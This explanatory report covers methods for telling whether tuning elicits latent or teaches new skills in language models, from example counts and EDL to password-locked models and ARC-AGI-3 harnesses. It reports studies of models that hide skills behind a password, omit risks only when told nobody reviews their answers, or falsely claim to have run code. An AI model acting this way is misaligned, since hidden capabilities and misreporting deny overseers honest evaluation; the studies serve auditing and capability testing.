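For language models, the comparison with learning from scratch rules out very little. An untrained network cannot learn to read from a few thousand exam questions, so it would never reach the target score, and any pre-trained model that did would count as capable. The comparison with pre-training data is just as lenient, because one per cent of a trillion words is 10 billion words, enough to teach a model a great deal. A better baseline is another pre-trained model that resembles the tested one but is thought to lack the skill.

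### How many examples a task needs

Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how fast one model improved on 30 tasks, from law and medicine to logic puzzles. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, separately on 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 examples of each task. To compare tasks, they rescaled accuracy:

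f(n) = (accuracy after n examples − untuned accuracy) / (ceiling − untuned accuracy).

The ceiling is human accuracy or the model's best result, whichever is higher. Plotting f against n gives the data-efficiency curve. The task's data efficiency is the curve's average height, which equals the area under it when both axes run from 0 to 1. If more data made the model worse, Je and Raffel kept the earlier, better score.

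They calculated the area with the number of examples on a logarithmic scale, because most of the change happens early. On this scale, 50 examples are already 46% of the way from 1 to 5,000. If a task reaches its ceiling at 50 examples, and a straight line joins that point to the start, the area is 0.46/2 + 0.54 = 0.77. If it stays at its starting level up to 500 examples and reaches the ceiling at 1,000, the area is 0.23. These four tasks show how widely the results varied:

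| Task | Untuned accuracy | Best accuracy after tuning | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out when events happened | 25% | 100% | 0.770 |
| Tracking objects that people swap | 20% | 95% | 0.256 |
| Spotting sentences that overrule a legal decision | 82% | 97% | 0.516 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 85% | 90% | 0.165 |

The first two tasks started at similar accuracies, but the model learned one of them far faster. Across all 30 tasks, untuned accuracy had a rank correlation of only −0.31 with the area, so you cannot tell from an ordinary test score how much tuning a model needs. Je and Raffel tuned on no fewer than 50 examples, and a task solved at that budget gets the top score of 0.770. A task that needed only five examples would have scored about the same.

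Some of the early gains probably came from learning the required answer format. Je and Raffel required an exact match, so a correct answer in the wrong format counted as an error. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the untuned model scored 26%, and tuning raised this to 88%. Random guesses in the right format would have scored higher than 26%, so many of the early errors were probably formatting errors.

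The area measures how quickly tuning closes the gap between a model's untuned score and the ceiling, so a model that already has the skill can still have a small area. The model already did well on BoolQ, scoring only five points below the ceiling, but tuning closed that gap slowly, and BoolQ has the smallest area of all 30 tasks. Because each model starts from its own untuned score, a researcher comparing the competence of two models should count the examples each needs to reach the same fixed accuracy.

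The ceiling can also be wrong. On MMLU, tuning raised accuracy from 25% to 65%, against a human level of 90%, and the model stayed below three quarters of the human level even with 10,000 examples. The model may lack the knowledge needed to close the rest of the gap, and a small set of exam questions cannot supply it.

Je and Raffel also found a way to estimate the area without tuning at every budget. Each example has a gradient, the direction in which training on it would push the model's weights. They took 32 labelled examples from those on which the model was least confident and measured how closely the gradients agreed. A model presumably needs fewer examples if they all push its weights the same way. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.675 with the area, and the predicted areas were off by 0.086 on average. But the conversion from agreement to area differs between model families, so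 a researcher still has to tune each new model on some tasks to calibrate the conversion.

### How many parameters have to change

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, restricted the number of parameters that tuning could change, instead of the number of examples. They expressed the result as the share of a gap:

gap recovered = (A_k − A₀) / (A_full − A₀),

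where A₀ is the score before tuning, A_k is the score after tuning k randomly chosen parameters, and A_full is the score after tuning all of them. With only 10 to 100 parameters, tuning recovered up to half of the gap. With thousands to tens of thousands, it recovered 95%. An S-shaped (logistic) curve described the relation across different tasks and families of models, including models trained to reason at length.

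A parameter can store only a limited amount of information. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. The rules of a programming language wouldn't fit in that space, so if tuning only 100 parameters makes a model much better at programming, most of what it needs must already have been elsewhere in the network. Tuning that few parameters could still teach something simple, such as always answering with a single letter. *Bits That Count* (2026) measures the information directly, as excess description length, instead of inferring a limit from the number of parameters.

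The counts are upper bounds on the smallest number of parameters needed, because Donoway and colleagues chose the parameters at random and a better choice might need fewer. Recovering 95% of the gap doesn't mean that 95% of the skill was latent, because the gap is measured against full tuning, which may have taught the model something new or failed to bring out everything it could do.

The same small amount of tuning can affect models very differently. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), tuning on 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 recovered much of the reasoning performance of a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, although they became better at predicting the text of such solutions. If the solutions had taught the skill, the smaller models should have benefited too.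 But larger models also tend to learn more from the same data, so faster learning could partly explain the difference.

### Comparison with control models

A control that differs from the tested model only in the trait under study makes this kind of inference safer. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used such controls to look for tendencies, meaning behaviour that a model can produce but rarely does. Their design would also suit a study of competence.

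They tuned each model on blatant examples of a behaviour, usually for 100 steps, and let training change only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters. Another language model then graded how strongly the behaviour appeared on new prompts. Because some behaviours are harder to learn than others, they divided the result by the score after tuning without the restriction:

R = (score with fraction p) / (score with all trainable parameters).

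A model with the hidden behaviour should reach a high R at a fraction where its control does not.

Kane and colleagues built five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair misbehaved in a particular way, such as leaving out obvious risks, but only if its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. The other model, the control, always behaved well. Ten prompting methods meant to provoke the behaviour produced it about equally often in both models. When the researchers tuned 5% of the parameters, the model with the hidden behaviour learned to show it more than the control did in all five pairs.

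The difference between the two models depended heavily on the fraction of parameters tuned. Neither model learned anything if the fraction was too small. If it was too large, both learned the behaviour and the difference disappeared, so tuning was evidently teaching the control something new. For most of the five behaviours, the difference was largest at 3% to 10%. For laziness, which meant completing only part of a list of tasks, it was largest at 10% to 50%.

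The method also worked when the examples were only related to the hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues used seven models from AuditBench, an independent test suite, and could distinguish them from the ordinary model on which all seven were based. For example, one of the seven had learned to be sceptical of AI legislation, and the researchers tuned it on answers that recommended releasing powerful models quickly.

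When no control model exists, a researcher can use control behaviours. An earlier search through many prompts found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it hadn't run, but found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for both other behaviours. This comparison is harder to interpret than one between paired models because the three behaviours may differ in how easy they are to learn from scratch.

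Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. An auditor also needs examples of the behaviour in advance and cannot tell from a positive result which situations trigger it.

### Tests with deliberately hidden competence

Testing whether tuning recovers a latent skill requires a model that certainly has one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden skill by tuning the models without the password. The score with the password measured how much there was to recover. The results below are for tuning on good demonstrations, most of which came from GPT-4 or an answer key.

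| Task | Demonstrations needed | Score after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Often just one | Close to the score with the password |
| Competition mathematics | Often just one | Close to the score with the password |
| Explaining what is wrong with a program | Very few | Well below the score with the password |
| MMLU | A few hundred | Close to the score with the password |

On the first three tasks, 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU probably needed more demonstrations because each answer is a single choice, which provides less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

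The shortfall in explaining faulty programs did not mean that the model had lost the skill. Reinforcement learning had produced the hidden skill, which was better than anything the model could learn by imitating the reference explanations. When Greenblatt and colleagues instead tuned the locked model on answers from the strong model it had learned to imitate, it recovered very nearly all of its performance on every task.

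Poor demonstrations limited the models more. Greenblatt and colleagues also tuned the models on answers from Llama 7B, which were often wrong. The tuned models did better than Llama 7B but often scored far below what they achieved with the password, and adding more demonstrations did not close the gap. This matters most for tasks that no available expert can do well, because nobody can then provide good demonstrations.

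Reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise good answers but no demonstrations. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems, trained on its 64 best answers, and repeated this 50 times. Such methods recovered most of the skill in programming and in explaining faults, if the locked model's visible performance was good enough at the start. But training can only reward a correct answer if the model sometimes produces one, and these methods did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a billion-parameter model that was very bad at it.

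In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) hid the skill in a way designed to make it harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions, the right prompts still revealed what the models could do, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the skill from the more resistant models. Combining techniques helped, but the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

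### What follows when tuning fails

If tuning fails to produce the skill, the model may lack it, but the experiments above suggest several other explanations. The demonstrations may have been poor or in a style that the model cannot imitate well. The model may never have produced a good answer during reinforcement learning, or earlier training may have made its weights slow to change. The researcher may have stopped tuning too soon. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly point out that someone might always find a better prompt.

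Failed tuning is more informative if the researcher has shown that the same procedure works on a known case. Suppose four demonstrations recover a deliberately hidden programming skill in one model, while 500 produce no improvement in another model of the same size and family. The second model then probably has no comparable skill, or has one that is hidden much more deeply.

Even this check may be too optimistic. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models specifically to do each task well when given the password, so the hidden skills may have been unusually easy to reactivate. In a toy experiment, models that learned to hide a skill from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned to hide it later. Developers could also use techniques designed to make a model resist tuning. It is therefore better to report a failed attempt with its conditions,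 such as "no improvement after 5,000 expert demonstrations", than to treat it as proof that the model lacks the skill.

### Whether tuning changes what is being measured

Tuning produces a different system, so a good score afterwards doesn't establish that the original system had the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that when fine-tuning undoes a model's safety training, for example, it is often unclear whether the tuning reveals hidden capabilities or reintroduces them. But they could be sure that their own models already had the skill, because they had hidden it there themselves.

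Interconnects' essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* treats most post-training as elicitation, but accepts that post-training can teach new skills. According to the essay, the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new, and it is often safer to assume the skill was already learned in pre-training. That may be a sensible working assumption for someone building a model, but it can't serve as evidence in a measurement of competence, because it assumes the answer.

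The simplest way to answer the objection that tuning taught the skill is to tune very little. One demonstration or a hundred parameters cannot contain a complex skill, so most of it must come from the model. This argument weakens as the amount of tuning grows, and it has little force at 5,000 examples. A closely matched control model helps in that range. If the same tuning gives the skill to the tested model but not to the control, the examples alone cannot explain the gain. Kane and colleagues showed that this comparison stops working when tuning is unrestricted, because both models then learned the behaviour.

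Improvement on problems unlike the tuning examples is further evidence that the skill was latent. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others as fully as demonstrations from all areas did. On MMLU, examples from one group of subjects usually restored much of the performance on the rest, though this varied by subject. A few algebra solutions contain almost no geometry, so the model must already have had the geometry skills. However, these models had learned to suppress all areas together, and tuning may have reversed that all at once. A naturally latent skill might have to be brought out one area at a time, so a lack of transfer between areas would not show that tuning had taught the skill.

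## Counting the information that retraining supplies

The number of examples is a poor measure of how much retraining a system needs. One example may resolve all of the system's uncertainty, while a thousand more may only repeat what it has already learned. Bits are a better unit in this respect, because an answer the system can already predict adds almost nothing to the count.

### The codelength of an answer

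Suppose a model gives probability p to the correct answer to a question. A code built from the model's predictions can transmit that answer in about −log₂ p bits, a number called the answer's codelength. An answer with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, an answer with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and an answer the model is certain of takes 0 bits. Apart from the unit, codelength is the same as the loss that developers usually train language models to reduce.

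Prequential coding, a method from the 1980s, extends this idea to a whole training set. Donoway, Joren and colleagues explain it in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) with an example in which Alice has a set of questions and their answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice and Bob start with identical copies of a model and agree on a training procedure.

1. Both copies predict the next answer.
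2. Alice sends Bob the correct answer in a code based on that prediction. The better the prediction, the shorter the message.
3. Both train their copies on the answer in the same way, so the copies stay identical.
4. They repeat this until Bob has every answer.

Bob now has the trained model, although Alice never sent him any of its parameters. The total length of her messages includes all the information that turned the old model into the new one, but it also includes noise. If even a fully trained model can't predict the answers perfectly, the total grows with every further answer Alice sends.

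### Surplus and excess description length

To remove the noise, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, count only the loss above a chosen target ε. Their measure is the surplus description length (SDL),

SDL = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε),

where L(i) is the expected loss on new examples after training on i of them. Once the loss falls to the target, further examples add nothing.

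Whitney and colleagues compared the layers of a trained network as starting points for learning a task. In one test, they labelled parts of speech using three layers of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The bottom layer had the lowest total codelength with 461 examples, but with 474,838 examples the middle layer had the lowest, at little more than half the bottom layer's total. With 461 examples, no layer had reached the target, so SDL gave only lower bounds and did not prematurely rank the bottom layer first.

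SDL needs enough data to reach the target. Donoway and colleagues replaced the target with the loss that the model actually ends up with, so that a researcher can compute the result from a training set of any size. Their measure is the excess description length (EDL),

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L_final,

where ℓᵢ is the codelength of the i-th answer just before the model trains on it, and L_final is the average codelength of new answers once training is over. The model may go through the training set many times, but only the first pass counts towards the sum. Later passes affect L_final.

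As an invented example, suppose a model's losses on four training examples are 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits, and its final loss is 0.2 bits. The total is 2.0 bits, so its excess description length (EDL) is 2.0 − 4 × 0.2 = 1.2 bits. Suppose a second model trains on 64 examples, at an average of 0.7 bits each, before it reaches the same final loss. Its EDL is 44.8 − 12.8 = 32 bits. The first model probably had most of the skill already. If it trained on 60 more examples at 0.2 bits each, for 64 in total, its EDL would still be 1.2 bits.

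### Toy models of learning

Donoway and colleagues worked through several simplified cases that help interpret such numbers. In the first, the labels are random, with k equally likely options. No model, before or after training, can encode each new label in fewer than log₂ k bits on average, so EDL averages zero. A network can memorise the training labels through repeated passes, but this does not help it predict new ones.

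EDL can leave out a large amount of memorisation. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters (small sets of weights added to a frozen model) on sequences of random tokens. An adapter with 197,000 parameters stored about 650,000 bits about its training sequences. On unseen sequences, it saved less than a quarter of a bit per sequence compared with treating all tokens as equally likely.

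The random-label result assumes that the model initially gives every label equal probability. One of Tan and colleagues' models expected ordinary text, so it initially needed 1,165 bits for a sequence that takes 704 bits to encode with equal probabilities. Such a model can learn that the tokens are random, which is a regularity, so its EDL would be positive.

In the second case, a single example shows the model which kind of answer is wanted. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". Suppose it considers eight ways of answering equally likely, and each leads to a different answer. One example then takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to encode and rules out the other seven ways. If the model makes no further mistakes, its EDL is 3 bits, however many questions it can now answer. EDL therefore measures how much information the training data supplied, and a small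 amount can produce a large improvement.

Donoway and colleagues state that an example with a yes-or-no label can add at most 1 bit. This limit holds on average for a well-calibrated model, but not for every label. If only one of eight equally likely rules predicts "yes", a "yes" has probability 1/8 and takes 3 bits to encode.

Rare situations contribute little to EDL. A rule that saves Δ bits in a share π of cases saves πΔ bits per case on average. If icy floors make up 1% of a robot's tests, and a rule for ice saves 2 bits on each icy floor, the rule saves an average of 0.02 bits per test. To measure how much a robot has to learn about ice, a researcher should train and test it only on icy floors.

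Some tasks require many separate pieces of knowledge. Suppose there are K concepts, each example involves one of them at random, and a model that has met a concept once saves Δ bits on every later example of it. Donoway and colleagues derive

EDL ≈ KΔ · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)].

With 100 concepts and a saving of 1 bit, the formula gives these values:

| Examples | Concepts seen | EDL | EDL per example |
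|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.5 bits | 0.05 |
| 100 | 63% | 26 bits | 0.26 |
| 179 | 83% | 53 bits | 0.30 |
| 500 | 99% | 96 bits | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 100 bits | 0.10 |

EDL per example rises at first, because each new concept lowers the final loss on all the examples, and falls once most examples are repeats. If a model already has the concepts, its EDL per example should fall from the start. Donoway and colleagues use this difference to tell teaching, which supplies a missing skill, from elicitation, which brings out a latent one. Total EDL alone can mislead, because after ten examples the model in the table has learned a tenth of the task, yet its EDL is lower than that of the model with the latent skill in the earlier example. If examples of known concepts add no loss and the target loss is zero, SDL would be at least 9.5 bits for the same ten examples.

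In the last case, the model also has to learn an output format, such as starting every answer with "The answer is". It usually learns the format within a few examples, which produces an early burst of EDL unrelated to the skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand.

### Evidence on elicitation and teaching

*Bits That Count* applied EDL to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Models needed orders of magnitude less information to reach comparable performance when they already had the skill than when they had to learn it. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large fraction of its best performance.

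In their theoretical paper, Donoway and colleagues summarise experiments on models that included Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a billion-parameter model named after the TinyStories collection. As the training set grew, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation but rose at first in teaching. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, EDL fell to nearly zero, so training effort alone had not produced the EDL measured with the original labels.

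Calling a skill latent because a model needs few bits to show it would make this evidence circular, so the researchers created the latent skill themselves. They first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then measured how much information it needed for the target task. It needed 10 to 100 times less than without the earlier training, and the pattern of EDL per token changed from that of teaching to that of elicitation. This is the most convincing result because the researchers knew what the model had already learned. However, as with the password-locked models, the skill had been trained recently and deliberately.

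*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) gives similar evidence without using EDL. It tuned language models on pairs of medical terms and their catalogue identifiers. Some models already contained information about a pair but did not reliably produce it when they always chose the most likely next token. This latent knowledge was the strongest predictor of how fast a model learned a pair, and a term that was latent in one model could be unknown to another.

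Donoway and colleagues also compared adapters with tuning all of a model's parameters. Adapters began to do worse when EDL exceeded a threshold, which was roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter in elicitation and above 1 bit in teaching. For an adapter with a million parameters, the threshold is 10,000 to 100,000 bits in elicitation and over a million in teaching.

The teaching threshold could plausibly reflect a lack of storage space. Tan and colleagues' adapters held 2.0 to 3.4 bits of random data per parameter, depending on their size and position in the network. *How much can language models memorize?* estimates about 3.6 bits per parameter for whole models. The elicitation threshold is at least 20 times below what adapters can hold, so a lack of space can't easily explain it. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are empirical and have no theoretical basis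 yet.

A few bits can also help a model without further training. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model improved its responses by asking a more capable model yes-or-no questions. With ten answers or fewer, it closed 23% to 72% of the performance gap on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. These bits are not comparable with EDL because they help with only one response.

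### Why the final loss has to be reported too

An EDL near zero fits a model that could already do the task and a model that learned nothing. The following invented cases all use the same 64 examples:

| Model | Loss before | Final loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a latent skill | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 bits |
| Learns the skill from the data | 1.0 | 0.2 | 32 bits |
| Already does the task well | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 bits |
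| Learns nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 bits |

Incomplete learning also lowers EDL. If the researcher stopped training the second model when its loss on new examples was still 0.5, its EDL would be 44.8 − 32 = 12.8 bits. The model would seem to need less information, but only because it had learned less. EDL can even be negative if training makes predictions on new examples worse.

Whitney and colleagues' results for recognising handwritten digits show how large this effect can be. They trained small networks on 31,936 examples, using either the raw pixels or a compressed version of each image. The total codelengths were similar, at about 5,000 and 4,900 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), but the final losses were 0.10 and 0.13. From these figures, EDL is about 1,800 nats for the pixels and 750 for the compressed images. By this measure the compressed images need less than half as much information, mainly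 because their network ended with a higher loss. SDL with a target of 0.1 gives 1,837 nats for the pixels and "more than 1,705" for the compressed images, which correctly leaves open which of the two needs less.

A fixed target is safer for comparing two systems when both can reach it. If one can't, the researcher can report its EDL together with its loss before and after tuning.

### Training settings and noise

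Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL depends on the training algorithm, using two learning rates, which control how far each update moves the parameters. Suppose that with a lower rate, the four answers in the first example take 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 bits to encode, and later passes still bring the final loss down to 0.2. EDL is then 2.1 bits instead of 1.2, although the model, data and final loss are the same.

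Batch size has a similar effect. Models usually train on several examples at once, and the codelength of every answer in a batch is measured before the update. If all four answers start with a codelength of 1.0 bit, a single batch of four gives an EDL of 4.0 − 0.8 = 3.2 bits. Donoway and colleagues regard the dependence on the algorithm as informative, since some procedures extract information more efficiently than others. But comparisons between systems have to use the same procedure, and even then the same learning rate may suit one system better than another.

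Random variation can hide a small EDL. Suppose the codelengths of individual answers have a standard deviation of 1 bit. With 1,000 training examples, the total has a standard error of about 32 bits. The average over 1,000 test examples is accurate to about 0.03 bits, but the formula multiplies that average by 1,000, which adds another 32 bits of uncertainty. The combined standard error is about 45 bits, too large to distinguish a latent skill at 1.2 bits from a taught one at 32. With 64 training examples and a very large test set, the standard error would be about 8 bits. Donoway and colleagues advise reporting the variation across datasets or across random orderings of the same data.

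### Other ways to count the bits

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use nearly the same quantity, which they call epiplexity, to choose good training data, so they want it to be high. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and they estimate it roughly by the area between the loss curve and the final loss. They stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular off-distribution task. The same caution applies to EDL, since a model that needs few bits to adapt to one set of new conditions may need many for another.

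In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) measure the result of training instead of the answers used for it. They compress a trained adapter and look for the smallest file that keeps 90% of the improvement on new examples. The same three datasets led to different file sizes across seven models, and the datasets' ranking by file size also varied between models. A measure of competence should vary in this way, because the information a model still needs depends on what it has already learned.

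File size also has weaknesses as a measure of this information. When David and colleagues compared two compression methods at about 1 bit per stored number, the one that reproduced the adapter's numbers slightly more accurately kept 3% of the improvement, while the other kept 86%. An adapter can also contain harmful changes. When David and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics questions paired with the reasoning for other questions, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. Compressing the adapter raised accuracy to 82.9%, above the original score.

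### Labels from the new conditions

Computing EDL for a system in new conditions requires correct answers from those conditions, for both training and testing. For the CoinRun agent, these could be an expert's actions in levels where the coin has moved. Correct answers, like good demonstrations, may be impossible to get for the hardest tasks.

Donoway and colleagues defined EDL for training on labelled examples and left reinforcement learning to later work. The two kinds of training can leave different amounts of information in a model, so a count for one can't be assumed to hold for the other. When Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on three-digit addition in both ways, training on labelled answers stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples as reinforcement learning did at the same accuracy. Learning from examples in a prompt may be easier to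 compare with fine-tuning, since *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) proposes a way to express both in the same bits.

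## Learning a new task without retraining

Tuning changes a system's weights, but current language models can also learn new tasks with their weights fixed, from worked examples in the prompt or from the results of their own actions. This can help a system stay competent outside its training distribution. A robot that slips for ten steps on an icy floor and then walks normally copes far better than one that slips all day, although their first ten steps look the same. Researchers can measure this difference by counting how many examples or actions a system needs before it performs well.

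### Skill and the experience behind it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a high score on a task says little about intelligence, because enough training data or built-in knowledge can produce high skill at almost anything. He defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Leaving out the averaging over tasks and training sequences, each task contributes

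skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are the share of the information needed for the task that the system starts with, and experience is the share it gains while learning. Generalisation difficulty is high if the situations the system learned from leave out much of what the final test requires.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task, and each gets a fifth of the necessary information from experience. If the first started with a fifth and the second with three fifths, their denominators (prior knowledge plus experience) are 0.4 and 0.8, so the second is half as efficient. A researcher who counted only experience would call them equally efficient.

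When a model's training data are unknown, a researcher can still measure its skill and count the examples or actions in the new task. The researcher cannot measure the model's priors, which depend on what it had already learned, or the generalisation difficulty, which depends on how far the task differs from its training data. Even with full training records, the researcher could only estimate these two quantities, because Chollet defined them through the lengths of shortest programs, which no algorithm can compute in general. The researcher must also decide where learning begins. Starting from the untrained network counts pre-training as experience, which makes a model trained on trillions of words look very inefficient. If learning begins with the finished model, the same text counts towards its priors.

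The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence, in the everyday sense, is only efficiency in acquiring skill, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Measuring competence in new conditions requires only this weaker claim.

To deal with the missing terms, Chollet designed tasks for which prior knowledge should matter little. In his first test, ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle gives a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a transformation, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The number of examples is fixed, so the score is the share of puzzles solved. The latest version lets the test-taker gather as much experience as it needs, within limits, and counts how much it gathers.

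### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released that version in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of 135 small games. Each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press one of up to five keys, undo, or click a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so fast reactions don't help. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning.

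Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine the rules the player has discovered. The designers used only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and characters that pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and cultural conventions, such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another. If a single program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

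Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished on their first encounter. It published 25 games as a demonstration. Of the private games, it uses 55 to test commercial models and 55 for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different rules.

As in CoinRun, the score alone can't distinguish a lack of skill from a wrong goal, since a model that has mastered the controls but aims for the wrong target may never finish a level. The recordings contain more information. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and the models' written reasoning for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

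### From actions to a score

For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took and uses the median person as the baseline. With an even number of people, it takes the slower of the middle two. If the baseline is h actions and the model takes a actions, the level score is

S = (h / a)²,

up to a maximum of 115%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. In practice, the foundation stops a model after five times the human median.

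The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. Unfinished levels score zero, and a cap prevents very efficient play on early levels from making up for them. Suppose that in a game with six levels, one model matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, which earns 0.25 on each, and then gets stuck. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) / 21 ≈ 23%. A second model that finishes all six levels with twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, so the two scores are close even though only the second model learned the whole game.

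The choice of baseline also affects the score. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at launch that the baseline was the second-best of ten players. Suppose five people finished a level in 20, 30, 40, 60 and 70 actions. A model that took 60 actions would score 25% against the second-best player and 44% against the median.

A score of 100% is well above typical human performance, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the published logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the demonstration games.

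Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for any length of time before each move, so the score measures how much experience it needs, not how much computation it uses. The foundation considered other resources, including time and computation, but chose actions because they allow a direct comparison with people. A model can cost much more per game than a person. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the 55 private games used for commercial models cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The human testers were paid about $13 per game they attempted, plus a bonus for each one they finished, and most of this money was for their time.

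### From under 1% to 100%

When the benchmark launched, every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.2% in July, then a record. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by November.

That last figure depends on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The foundation now reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The most recent Standard scores for three of the models below come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on results the foundation released on 4 December.

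| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 leads with one harness and GPT-6.2 Astra with the other. With the Provider Adapter, the scores are too close to the maximum to show much about which model learns faster, but the action counts are still somewhat informative. With that harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer per level.

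ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. So for these models, most of the difference in score probably comes from whether they discover the rules at all. The foundation had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

### The model and its memory

When a model's weights are fixed, it has to store everything it learns during a game outside them. The official harness at the time deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the demonstration games rose from 13.3%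 to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

The same model scored much higher with a more elaborate harness. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe Schema, which has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and plan its moves inside the program. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% this way, with the same weights as in the other two tests. Some of the increase came from repeat attempts, because Zeng and colleagues reran, with more reasoning, every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

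The useful question about these scores is where the skill came from. A harness can contribute skill by preserving what the model has found out or by supplying strategies that a person worked out beforehand. It makes little sense to ask which score belongs to the model alone, because a model with no memory of the game could not learn it, just as a person who forgot each move could not.

Testing on new games helps show whether a harness's gains come from human knowledge of particular games. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses while they could see only three games, then tested the harnesses on others. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness evidently contained a strategy that suited some games and not others. The Provider Adapter consists of general features that developers also use in their products,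 and its near-perfect scores come from private games, so human knowledge of those games can't explain the gain. The Decoder reported that the foundation at first left developers' own settings out of its official scores to keep comparisons fair.

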